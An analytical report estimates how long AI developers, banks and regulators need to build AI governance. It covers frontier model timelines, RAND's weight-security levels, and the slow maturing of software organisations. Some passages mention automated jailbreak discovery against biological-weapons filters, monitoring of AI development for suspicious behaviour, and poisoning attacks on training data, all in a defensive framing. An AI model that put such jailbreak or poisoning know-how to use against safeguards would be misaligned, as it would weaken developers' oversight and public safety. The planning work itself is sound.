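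Organisations that use AI but don't develop it get very little notice of new frontier models. OpenAI publicly raised the possibility that Astra was Critical on 7 August and began its rollout 27 days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a launch to a limited set of organisations, with all paying ChatGPT users to follow "over the coming days". OpenAI kept the most dangerous cyber capabilities for a small group of vetted users, which gives a bank or hospital some protection until an open-weight model catches up. By early December, Zvi was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model (*AI #197*), so a bank that took three months to review the original Astra would have finished with a newer version already waiting for review.

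### The case for a longer window

Sceptics point out that AI does much worse at real work than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI published about AI agents inside their own companies. Agents achieved an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmarks imply that agents can handle tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

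A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, real work would trail the benchmarks by only 20 months. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because performance at 80% success improved much more slowly between June and October than would be expected from the benchmarks. If he is right, an organisation that takes its dates from METR's chart will expect automated research years too early.

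Progress looks less flat in OpenAI's own numbers at lower success rates. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle with a success rate of about 23% had doubled in less than seven months. Success also varied by type of task, with agents succeeding in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

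The success rate that matters depends on the danger. A company that wants to hand research over to AI needs high reliability, since people have to find and repair every failure. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt has a 35% chance of working and the attempts are independent, five attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. Naam's figures are therefore a good reason to expect automated research later, but a weaker reason to expect the same of dangerous hacking.

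In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are scored automatically by a computer, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely punish mistakes. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR accepts much of the point about realism, and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Hacking fits METR's kind of task better than most work does, because an attacker either gets in or doesn't, but a real network has defenders, and a clumsy attempt can alert them.

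Progress may also slow because companies run short of power and chips. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the acceleration will last only as long as companies can keep increasing those inputs, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. METR, however, concluded that more computing power did not explain the speed-up. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because so much of METR's evidence is redacted. A shortage would delay the next generation of models but would not remove those that already exist.

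Sceptics of the most aggressive forecasts have a reasonably good record. Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can now handle by a factor of more than 100. But trend-followers at METR underestimated AI performance on benchmarks. Organisations have little reason to assume that either side's errors will continue.

### Windows by type of organisation

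The table shows the time from December 2026 until each kind of organisation must be ready. Zero means the model already exists or the organisation may already have crossed the threshold.

| Organisation | What it has to be ready for | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Critical cyber capability | Zero at OpenAI |
| Leading developer | The next tier of danger | About six or seven months, if OpenAI's interval repeats |
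| Leading developer | AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Possibly zero at Anthropic; about 18 months to Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder; longer if Naam is right |
| Follower, including open-weight developers | Its own model at Astra's level | About one to nine months |
| New developer that trains its own model | A model near the best | About 28 months at xAI's speed, longer for most |
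| New developer that builds on open weights | The strongest open model | Zero |
| Bank, hospital or ministry | Use of the newest model on sale | Zero for current models; days or weeks of notice for the next |
| Bank, hospital or ministry | Attackers with an open model at Astra's level | About one to nine months |
| Regulator that supervises products on the market | The next launch | Weeks to months |
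| Regulator that can block training or internal use | The same models as the leading developer | The same as the leading developer |

If the sceptics are right and research automation takes another decade, the window in the third row would be far longer. The windows for Astra's level would lengthen much less, because Astra already exists and followers need only catch up with it.

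## What has to be built, and why it takes years

Whether nine months is enough depends on what the developer has to build. A working governance system has seven parts: a written policy, a safety team, capability tests, security for the model weights, a release process in which someone can say no, incident response, and outside review. Companies have published dates for only some of these, so a planner has to guess the dates for the rest.

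### Policy, people, tests and decisions

The written policy, or frontier safety framework, is the quickest part to produce. With a template, a small company could probably write a first version within a month. Developing a policy that staff can use to settle a hard case takes much longer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers thresholds, safeguards, risk reports, outside review and how the company will respond to its competitors. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists seven versions that took effect between September 2023 and April 2026, the first of which lasted 13 months.

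The safety team needs security specialists, engineers who can run tests, and people who can design those tests in biology, hacking and AI research. The team is working properly when testing continues while any one member is on holiday. Everything else except the policy depends on this team. Hiring a first small group and settling them in could plausibly take six months, but that is only a guess.

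Capability tests consist of tasks, methods for getting the model to do its best, and people who can interpret the results. The results must be reliable enough to decide a release and must arrive before the decision. Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks, a recent example of related work, took about seven and a half months from plan to completion. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reports that the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of the filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic already had the staff, the filters and years of experience, and the system tests safeguards, which is only part of the testing a developer needs. A newcomer would probably need at least as long to build its first full set of tests.

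The company has to settle what evidence a release decision requires, who makes the decision, and who can overrule that person. A manager can write this down in a day, but the arrangement works only once somebody has refused a release and the refusal has held. That depends on tests good enough to justify a refusal, and tests can be late. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes an auditing goal, in force from February to October 2026, with a warning that some techniques for examining a model's internal workings might take longer than the time before its first release. Under that goal, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, let staff use a new model internally before the audit was complete, provided the audit followed within a reasonable period.

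The policy's wording also affects how easily an officer can refuse a release. If the policy asks only for a good argument, the officer has a harder case to make, since the people who want the release will have arguments too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, once Anthropic's models can automate AI research, the company commits to pursuing the goals in its roadmap. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version contains almost no meaningful commitments about decisions to release models.

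Incident response requires a plan, people on call, and the power to cut off a user, a member of staff or a model. It also depends on monitoring to detect break-ins. Anthropic is still building some of this. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development that AI will search for suspicious behaviour, and a system that investigates some cyberattacks with little or no human help. A small developer could write a response plan in weeks. Rehearsing it and fixing what goes wrong might take another three or four months, though this is again a guess.

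Outside review comes last because reviewers need something to examine. Watts Humphrey, who led the Software Engineering Institute's early work on maturity, described its assessments in *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (1992). The assessors spent one week on site and typically interviewed 50 or more people, but preparation and follow-up took at least four to six months. When government buyers sent evaluators to software contractors, the evaluators asked for records such as approval documents and minutes of change-review meetings. They quickly caught the few contractors that pretended to have procedures they had never used. An AI developer that has never made a formal release decision has no such records to show, however good its policy is. It must also find one of the few qualified reviewers.

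Anthropic strengthened this part of its system only in April 2026, 31 months after its first policy. It authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, to request outside review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### RAND's five security levels

Security has the longest lead times and the clearest scale. The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts and defined five levels of protection for model weights. Each level corresponds to a more capable class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below.

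| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Security training for all staff, outside security reviews, all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Software that lets people use the weights without copying them, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
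| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, tests of employees' integrity, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave works because model weights are large. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the connection lets out one gigabyte a day. A thief who had broken through every other defence would still need about 1,000 days to copy the model. At level 5, staff face similar limits and have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. These limits may rule out training one model across several data centres.

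A company cannot make up for a weakness in one area of security by spending more in another. It may guard its main copy of the weights perfectly and still lose the model through a forgotten second copy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* notes that RAND identified 38 kinds of attack, and a defender has to consider all of them.

RAND's experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require, but they disagreed about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. An estimate of how long level 5 takes to build therefore depends on which requirements it assumes.

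Some companies have planned to stop well short of it. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind's framework at the time called for only level 2 when a model could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Level 2 does not protect a model against criminal syndicates or a dishonest employee.

### How long the highest level takes

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible with existing technology, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It said some of the measures might take years, but gave no figure. It generally advised completing one level before investing in the next. A company that had to move up several levels within a few years should instead identify the slowest measures at the higher levels and start them straight away.

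In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart said in a talk, *Security* (2025), that the SL5 Task Force wanted American AI companies to have the option of level 5 within three years. Thiergart co-leads the task force, a group of engineers and security officials. She estimated that most leading developers were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that the industry was "about three years late". The group's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), gives the target as 2028 or 2029. It aims for companies to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to, once they have made the long preparations.

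The best available estimate is therefore two to four years from early 2026. It deserves some caution, because it is a target set by people who want to achieve level 5, and nobody has yet built such a system. Nevo, who led RAND's report, also thought that the United States was "years away" from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. He proposed that the government coordinate the work over two to three years.

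Most of the delay comes from buildings, chips and staff vetting. The draft standard requires rooms whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with shielding against radio signals and as few windows as safety codes allow. Builders have to include much of this in the design from the start. Nevo recommends building small pilot facilities before full-scale construction, which he expects to cost tens of billions of dollars.

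Chips take years because manufacturers have to include the security features before they finalise the design. A customer who asks for a feature once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. Under the draft standard, AI chips should keep their memory private even if an attacker controls the computer around them, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor for that protection. An AI developer cannot finish this work by itself, however much it spends on its own staff.

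Thiergart thinks US government security clearances are too slow for vetting staff at AI companies, many of whose engineers are foreign citizens. The draft standard instead proposes five tiers of private vetting, with background forms for everyone and interviews for staff in the upper tiers. Only people in the top tier could enter the most secure rooms without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. The standard does not settle whether any private scheme could keep out a determined state.

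Detecting hidden attacks in data from outside the company may take longer than all of these, because nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. Such attacks target the model that trains on the data, and existing detection methods do not work well enough against skilled attackers. Better detection requires a research breakthrough, which a company cannot schedule the way it can schedule the construction of a quarantine area for new data.

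Some parts can move faster than expected, as Anthropic found in 2026. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, listed the controls it needed, and begun to introduce them. However, it had put most of its effort into measuring the loss of productivity and had not built physical security to match. The prototype is therefore good evidence that the software work can progress within months, but little evidence of how long the physical work would take.

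The six-month switch would be valuable to a company that had finished its preparations. OpenAI took about six months to go from treating a model as High in cyber capability to being unable to rule out Critical, so a company that started to switch at the first point would finish at about the second. The target date for the preparations is more worrying. The draft standard is mainly meant for a company that is about to automate its AI research completely, which Anthropic thinks could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027, at least a year before level 5 is meant to be available.

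Securing a model's weights, even perfectly, would not protect the techniques that make models better, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for these techniques and lists 44 kinds of attack. A developer that wants to keep them from a rival state has to build defences for them as well as for its weights.

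### Which chain of work sets the total

Some of the seven parts can be built at the same time, while others have to wait. The table shows this for the developer whose next model is nine months away, assuming the company needs security level 3. The durations are rough estimates.

| Part | What has to come first | Months of work | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy with provisional thresholds | Nothing | 1 | Month 1 |
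| Safety team | Nothing | 6 | Month 6 |
| Incident response | Safety team | 4 | Month 10 |
| Capability tests | Safety team | 7 | Month 13 |
| Security level 3 | Nothing, if contractors start the work | 18 | Month 18 |
| Three release decisions, four months apart | Capability tests | 8 | Month 21 |
| First outside review | A record of those decisions | 5 | Month 26 |

The longest chain takes 26 months. It runs from the team to the tests, then through three release decisions to the first outside review. When the model is ready in month 9, the company will have a policy, a team and some of its security. Its tests will still be four months from completion, so whoever decides on the release will have to rely on partial results or wait.

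The company could shorten the chain by inviting reviewers after a single decision. The first review would then finish in month 18, but the reviewers would have only one case to use in judging whether staff follow the procedure.

Thresholds and tests depend on each other. A threshold can't stop a release if nobody can measure whether a model has reached it, and testers need to know which ability to look for. A company can start with borrowed thresholds and revise them as its tests improve, which is why the policy in the table is provisional.

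The figure for security is the least certain. Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements across its systems by July 2027. It was already working on this goal in early May 2026, so one of the richest AI companies expects the work to take at least 14 months. A smaller company starting from almost nothing could well need more than 18 months. If it needed more than 26 months, security would determine the total instead. Security already determines the total for a company that has to reach level 5, because the company will still be waiting for the building and the chips after finishing everything else.

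Plans like this also tend to slip. Humphrey cites an unpublished review of 17 large software contracts for the US Department of Defense. The contracts were scheduled to take 28 months on average and overran by an average of 20 months, and none finished on time. If the developer's plan overran in the same proportion, the 26 months would become about 45. There is no obvious reason to expect better estimates from a company building its first safety team, though that work differs from writing military software.

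### Why money shortens the work only partly

If the developer spends enough to halve the time for hiring and building tests, the chain shortens from 26 months to 19.5. Doubling the budget again would save only about three more months, because the release decisions and the review still take 13. Both estimates assume that money can halve the time for the earlier steps, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

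The first obstacle is a shortage of specialists. For level 3, RAND requires a security team with practical experience of advanced, persistent attackers, who can stay inside a network for months. Level 4 also requires experience of dealing with intelligence agencies and the skill to find software flaws that nobody else knows about. Few people can have learned this outside governments and the largest technology companies. A developer can hire such a person from another developer by offering a higher salary, but that sets the other developer back. More money can train new specialists, but not by next year. The need for scarce skills is well documented, but the time it takes to train people for AI safety work is not, so the shortage plausibly causes delays whose length is hard to estimate.

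New staff also take up the time of existing staff. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers produce little at first, and colleagues have to stop work to teach them. A larger team also has more coordinating to do, because the number of pairs who may need to talk rises from 10 in a team of five to 45 in a team of ten.

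Suppose five testers have 20 person-months of work left, which would take them four months. The company hires five more people, and training them takes up half of the original testers' time for three months. During those three months the team completes 7.5 person-months of work. All ten then need another month and a quarter to finish, so the job takes four and a quarter months instead of four. With 60 person-months left, the same hires would cut the job from 12 months to eight and a quarter, so doubling the staff still wouldn't halve the time.

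Brooks drew his law from experience and admitted that it was a gross oversimplification. It probably applies to building capability tests, since much of that is software work with a deadline. It applies less well to guarding a building or vetting staff, where a new person can often start after a short course. The law also suggests that Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and security will help sooner than hiring as many outsiders would, because the transferred employees already know the company's systems.

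The management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool described a broader version of this idea in a 1989 article on how firms build assets that they cannot buy. They used the term "time compression diseconomies" to mean that doing the same work in half the time costs more and achieves less. One of their examples is a business student who crams a two-year course into one year and learns less, even with twice the effort. Similarly, if an AI developer held eight incident drills in one month instead of one every three months for two years, staff would not have time to fix the problems they found in the first drill before the second.

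Dierickx and Cool made a theoretical argument about firms in general, so applying it to AI governance is an analogy. One recent result also counts against applying it everywhere. Anthropic's automated system found jailbreaks in 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bug bounties had taken weeks to months, and its results were at least as good. A company can speed up work that machines do much more easily than work in which people have to learn from one attempt before they start the next.

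Some faults appear only when people use a procedure. In February 2026 Anthropic planned to check samples of its training data for conflicts with the document that sets out how its models should behave. The checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and by October it had stopped running them routinely. In another project, the company began signing its models' internal outputs to confirm which model had produced them, and in doing so found a rare, harmless fault. With more money, Anthropic might have launched both projects sooner, but it would still have had to run them to find out which was worth keeping. Both cases come from the company's own account, but they are direct evidence from a leading developer, which most of the other mechanisms lack.

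McClure and Gerdau cite weaker evidence from a survey in which companies experienced in using AI reported more problems with regulatory compliance than newcomers did. The experienced companies may have discovered difficulties that the newcomers had yet to meet, or they may have been attempting harder things. A developer that released models more often could find its faults sooner, but would have less time to correct its procedures before the next release.

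Safety staff may also need time to gain authority. A chief executive can give them a veto in a single email, but nobody knows whether it will hold until they use it against a launch that the company badly wants. Suppose a company releases four models a year and safety staff seriously object to one of them. Their veto then gets one test a year, whatever their budget. If management backs them, product teams will probably start raising problems earlier and planning for a possible refusal, but if it overrules them, their later objections will carry less weight.

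This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 do not show how the people who ordered them got that authority. RAND lists a security team with the power to refuse compromises among the requirements for level 4, but does not estimate how long it takes to create one. Authority might also come quickly, for example from a law that makes an executive personally liable for a release.

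Finally, the people who could build governance usually have other work. Humphrey wrote that "few projects can build their process while they simultaneously build their product", because a mature process takes time and resources that a project with a deadline doesn't have. He thought the most serious problems lay in the whole organisation's procedures and culture, which a project manager usually can't fix. At an AI developer, the engineers who understand a new model well enough to test it are often busy finishing it.

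Safety projects compete with each other for staff. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its work on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could speed up its general security improvements. The company thought this would do more for safety, and it may have been right, but it could not do both on time. Commercial pressure makes the choice harder. Nevo argues that an AI company that spends heavily on security puts itself at a disadvantage unless its rivals do the same, and some developers have dissolved safety teams.

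Survey figures suggest that money spent on AI does not automatically go to governance. McClure and Gerdau report that the readiness of companies' AI governance fell from 44% to 42% in a year when their AI budgets grew. The change is small and based on what nearly 8,000 business leaders said about their own firms. Most of the money was presumably for AI products, so the survey doesn't show what would happen if a company spent the same amount on governance.

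Competition for staff is probably the easiest of these obstacles for managers to remove, because they decide who works on what. Humphrey noted that manufacturers had typically taken 10 to 20 years to adopt effective process methods, and he thought software firms could easily take as long. But he blamed much of the delay on management and culture, and believed organisations could change surprisingly fast when the need was great enough and people agreed on the solution. The break-in at Hugging Face may have created such a need at OpenAI, which was rewriting its framework within weeks. Such agreement can free staff and settle who has authority, but a company that needs a more secure chip must still wait for the manufacturer to design it.

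## How long software organisations took to mature

The 26 months in that plan are an estimate, but there are measurements of similar work at software firms. Since 1987, assessors have rated thousands of software organisations on the five-level maturity scale, and some were later reassessed. Those that moved up usually took about two years per level.

### Time between levels

Will Hayes and Dave Zubrow of the Software Engineering Institute made the most direct measurement in *Moving On Up* (1995). They timed how long 48 organisations with at least two assessments on record took to move from one level to the next. According to El Emam and Goldenson's *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (1999), the move from level 1, where staff improvise, to level 2, where managers plan and track each project, took 30 months on average. The median was 25 months, lower than the mean because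 some organisations took far longer. For the move to level 3, where the whole organisation has one documented process, the mean and median were both 25 months.

The same review has lower figures from a US Air Force-sponsored study of 33 companies and from AlliedSignal Aerospace sites. El Emam and Briand (1997) also give times for Hughes Aircraft and Raytheon.

| Source of the figures | Step | Months |
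|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Zubrow | 1 to 2 | Mean 30, median 25 |
| Hayes and Zubrow | 2 to 3 | Mean 25, median 25 |
| Air Force study, organisations then at level 2 | 1 to 2 | 12 to 36, mean 21 |
| Air Force study, organisations then at level 3 | 1 to 2 | 22 to 24, mean 23 |
| Air Force study, organisations then at level 3 | 2 to 3 | 12 to 20, mean 17.5 |
| AlliedSignal, several sites | 1 to 2, and 2 to 3 | 12 to 14 for each step |
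| Hughes Aircraft, division of 500 professionals | 1 to 2 | 18 |
| Raytheon, laboratory of 400 engineers | 1 to 3 | Within 60 |

The fastest step in the table took 12 months, three months longer than the developer in the example has. The two steps to level 3 together took 55 months on Hayes and Zubrow's averages, about 40 in the Air Force study and 24 to 28 at AlliedSignal. If the seven months between OpenAI's two cyber designations is typical, the best models would cross three such thresholds in the time an average organisation takes to move up one level.

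The first step matters most to a company that still improvises, and the time it took varied widely. In the Air Force study, the slowest organisation took three times as long as the fastest, so an average is a poor guide to any one company. The sources all date from the 1990s, and the table has no times for the steps to levels 4 and 5.

### Cost, size and starting point

Some of the firms that published their costs spent surprisingly little. According to El Emam and Briand, Hughes paid $45,000 for its assessment and $400,000 for a two-year improvement programme, or about $800 per professional in the division. It reported savings of $2 million a year. Raytheon spent $1 million a year on its laboratory, and each AlliedSignal site in the data had at most 4% of its staff in the group running the improvement work. Firms whose programmes failed had less reason to publish, so these costs may not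 be typical. But an AI developer could easily afford several times as much, and the work at Hughes and Raytheon still took years.

Larger organisations seem to take longer. The most detailed figures come from Software Productivity Research, a consultancy that divides improvement into seven stages. These stages do not correspond to the five maturity levels. The table gives the calendar months for each stage.

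| Stage | Under 100 staff | 101 to 1,000 | 1,001 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Management | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Processes and methods | 4 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| New tools | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Infrastructure and specialisation | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reuse of software | 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Industry leadership | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 26 | 38 | 57 | 76 |

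Some of these stages have little to do with AI governance, since a developer can control its releases without learning to reuse code. The first three stages are closest to what maturity levels 2 and 3 require. They take 9 months in a company with fewer than 100 staff, 14 in one with up to 1,000, and 31 in the largest. A developer with 80 staff and nine months left might just finish in time if nothing slipped, while one with 300 staff would be five months late.

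The threefold difference between the smallest and largest companies depends on one consultancy's records of its own clients. Hayes and Zubrow's report did not give the sizes of its organisations. *After the Appraisal* (Goldenson and Herbsleb, 1995), a survey of people at 56 assessed organisations, found no consistent relation between size and maturity level. However, about a third of the respondents worked in organisations with 70 or fewer software staff and another third in organisations with 200 or more, so the survey may have included few very large organisations. An organisation's level on one date is also weak evidence of how fast it got there. Larger companies plausibly take longer because they have more teams to retrain, but how much longer is uncertain.

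An organisation's starting point probably matters as much. El Emam and Goldenson describe a formula for the effort that software firms need to meet ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Researchers fitted it to 28 registered organisations in Canada and the United States:

ln(effort) = −2.793 + 0.692 ln(staff) + 0.74 ln(non-compliance)

Effort is in person-months, and non-compliance is the percentage by which the organisation falls short of the standard at the start. Doubling the staff raises the effort by about 62%, and doubling the non-compliance raises it by about 67%. The researchers tested the formula on five other organisations. One with 108 staff and 15% non-compliance needed 13 person-months. Another had only 45 staff but met none of the standard, and needed 36 person-months, about ten more than the formula predicted.

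A small company starting from nothing can therefore have more work to do than a company twice its size that already has most of its procedures. The small company would need four people working full time to complete 36 person-months of work in nine months, but the developer in the example has one researcher, who already has other duties.

### Level 2 in six months

Global Analytic Information Technology Services, which checked software for the US Federal Aviation Administration, went much faster than any organisation in the table. In November 2005 its owners decided to obtain a level 2 rating within five months, and the company took six months. The rating was under Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which grew out of the original model. George Jackelen, who led the project, described it in CrossTalk (2007), a journal of defence software engineering.

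The owners chose the programme for appraisal because they thought it was already mature. It had 19 full-time staff, had been running for almost two years, and received outstanding ratings in customer surveys. Its contract required it to follow IEEE 1012, an international standard for checking software, so it already had a written project plan. Staff reviewed each other's products before delivery.

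The improvement team therefore spent much of its time writing down what people already did and matching existing documents to the requirements. It moved documents that were on individual laptops to a shared store. It also had to add missing details, such as how the programme controlled changes to its documents. Two people worked on the project almost full time and several others part time. A senior manager sponsored the work, and the lead appraiser visited several times before the formal appraisal to point out what was missing.

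The programme spent the six months turning existing working habits into an official rating. It had developed those habits over almost two years, so the whole process took about two and a half years, close to Hayes and Zubrow's average of 30 months for the first step. An AI developer that had tested every release for two years and kept the results could plausibly satisfy an auditor within six months, but the developer with nine months to go has no such habits to document.

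Jackelen offered the case as evidence that an organisation with competent project management can reach level 2 within six months, but he added that not every attempt would succeed even within 18 months. The whole division received a level 2 rating based on one 19-person team, because the programme accounted for over 67% of the division's work.

The same issue describes a slower case, the 309th Software Maintenance Group of the US Air Force, which took about four years to adopt CMMI and reach level 5. It moved its final appraisal from late 2005 to June 2006 after limits on funding slowed the teams fixing its weaknesses. Rushby Craig, who led the group's process work, thought the delay helped because it gave the changes time to take hold. A separate group had to check the evidence before a project could count a weakness as fixed, and Craig believed that without this check some of the weaknesses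 would have turned up again in a later appraisal.

### What happened after an assessment

Most organisations found improvement slower than they had hoped. Goldenson and Herbsleb's *After the Appraisal* surveyed 167 people whose organisations had been assessed in 1992 or 1993, and 138 replied. The respondents included software managers, senior developers and the people who ran the improvement programmes. All three groups gave similar answers, so the results do not just reflect the enthusiasm of those running the programmes.

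Nearly all the respondents said their organisation had drawn up an action plan, and more than 70% said it had changed its procedures, at least in pilot projects. But 77% said improvement had taken longer than they expected, 68% said it had cost more, and 72% said shortages of time and resources had often held it back. Another problem, reported by 42%, was that events and crises had displaced improvement work. About a quarter thought nothing much had changed. An AI developer can expect similar interruptions, for example when a rival releases a better model and managers want everyone to work on the response.

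El Emam and Goldenson report a smaller survey of people who, 44 to 90 weeks earlier, had sponsored assessments under a different standard. Eleven of 13 said improvement was taking longer than expected, and 11 of 14 said crises had overtaken it. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the problem was not limited to one maturity model.

Some organisations did much better than others. Every respondent who reported marked success throughout the organisation also reported that senior managers monitored the work. Success was also more common where:

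- the people responsible did the work in paid time, as part of their normal job;
- their colleagues respected them;
- technical staff took part;
- the work had enough staff and resources;
- everyone understood the goals.

Three-quarters of the respondents who reported little or no success described a lot of office politics, compared with barely a quarter of those who reported marked success. Neither special rewards nor managers' understanding of the technical staff's problems made a consistent difference.

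Many of these factors tend to occur together, so Goldenson and Herbsleb could not easily tell which mattered most. El Emam, Goldenson and colleagues (1998) reanalysed the data in *Success or Failure?*, using one answer per organisation for each question. They repeatedly split the organisations into groups, each time by the factor that best separated the more successful from the less successful. Clear goals and consistent direction from senior management came out as the most important, though their effect depended on how committed and how political the organisation was.

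The analysis was exploratory, and people whose programmes succeeded may remember their managers as more attentive than they were. Still, the chief executive of an AI developer could act on most of these findings this week by setting a clear goal, giving respected engineers time for safety work and asking about progress every month. The two studies measured success but not speed, so the number of months this would save is unknown.

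### Which way the measurements err

Hayes and Zubrow's times leave out organisations that were never reassessed, or were reassessed at the same level. There can be many such organisations. In the Software Engineering Institute's *Process Maturity Profile* (2005), only 74 of the 782 organisations appraised on CMMI had had a second appraisal. Many of the others had not had time, since the appraisals began in 2002. But in *After the Appraisal*, 77% of respondents from level 1 organisations believed their organisation was still at level 1 one to three years later. If half of all level 1 organisations moved up within 25 months, that figure should probably have been lower.

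An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 100 organisations at level 1, 40 reach level 2 after 24 months, 20 reach it after 48 months, and 40 never do. The median is 24 months among those that succeed but 48 months for the whole group, because the fiftieth organisation reaches level 2 in month 48. A planner also has to allow for the chance of never finishing. In the earlier worked example, if that chance were one in five regardless of the arrival date, the probability of being ready in time would fall from 71% to 57%.

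The timing of assessments causes an error in the opposite direction. In the early 1990s organisations usually waited 18 to 36 months after starting an improvement plan before having another full assessment. An organisation that met the level 2 requirements in month 15 but was assessed in month 25 counts as having taken 25 months. This may be one reason both of Hayes and Zubrow's medians are 25 months. Leaving out unsuccessful organisations probably matters more, because waiting for an assessment adds months at most, while some organisations may never move up.

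Many of the measured organisations also had a strong financial reason to hurry, because the US government used the scale to judge its suppliers and a good rating could help a firm win work. In *After the Appraisal*, all the respondents who reported level 3 worked for government contractors, although commercial firms had started later. An AI developer whose customers never ask about its governance would probably take longer.

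Firms that need a rating may also care more about the rating than about the work. Humphrey and three colleagues warned of this in CrossTalk, where they noted that some organisations achieved high ratings without performing better. In the same issue, Mike Phillips of the Software Engineering Institute explained that the institute had revised its appraisal method partly to increase confidence that the results reflected genuine improvement. If some ratings don't reflect such improvement, organisations take longer to mature than the measured times suggest.

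The ratings seem to reflect real differences in performance. Goldenson and Herbsleb found that 80% of respondents at level 3 rated their organisation's ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39% at level 1. The respondents knew their organisation's rating, which may have influenced their answers, but the pattern also held for product quality and staff morale.

More fundamentally, organisations may not have to climb the levels in order. El Emam and Goldenson found no evidence for or against the idea that successful organisations naturally develop in this sequence. They cite an earlier theory by Nolan, who in 1973 derived four stages in the growth of company computing departments from the budgets of three firms. The theory entered textbooks, but researchers who tested it could not confirm most of its predictions, and the supposed signs of maturity did not reliably advance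 together.

More than 80% of the respondents in *After the Appraisal* thought that the software scale gave valuable direction on what to improve first, but other orders may also work. If an AI developer can safely build the parts it needs most before the rest, the measured times overstate how long those parts take. The argument that firms without basic management abandon advanced practices under pressure is a reason to doubt that a developer can skip much.

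The largest uncertainty is whether AI governance takes as long to build as better software management did. Software firms had to change how hundreds of engineers worked every day. A small AI developer may release only a few models a year, so it could begin with a few people and one decision at a time. The times measured at software firms are probably longer than such a developer would need to set up a release procedure.

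The times software organisations took are probably too short for capability tests and security. Project planning and version control were already familiar in 1990, and a firm could copy them from a book, but researchers are still working out how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The standard an AI developer has to meet may also keep rising, unlike the fixed standard for level 2, and its safeguards have to work against people who are trying to break them.

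## How fast banks, nuclear operators and other high-risk organisations changed

A software firm with poor procedures risked losing a contract, but a failure at a large bank, at a nuclear plant or on a submarine can do far more damage. Governments or whole industries have forced such organisations to reform. They often created new rules or safety bodies within months. Performance took longer to improve, sometimes more than ten years, and some organisations have hardly improved at all.

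### Deadlines set by regulators

The financial crisis that began in 2007 exposed how badly large banks tracked their risks. Their data sat in separate computer systems, and many could not quickly add up what they stood to lose if a particular borrower failed. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, published BCBS 239, a set of principles for collecting and reporting this data. Eleven of them apply to banks. The most important banks had until 1 January 2016 to comply, according to WatersTechnology's *BCBS 239 Wasn't The Start of Risk Data Aggregation*.

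*Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), the Basel Committee's latest report to count compliant banks, found that only two of 31 banks fully complied with the principles in June 2022, more than six years after the deadline. Earlier reports had found one fully compliant bank, then three, then none.

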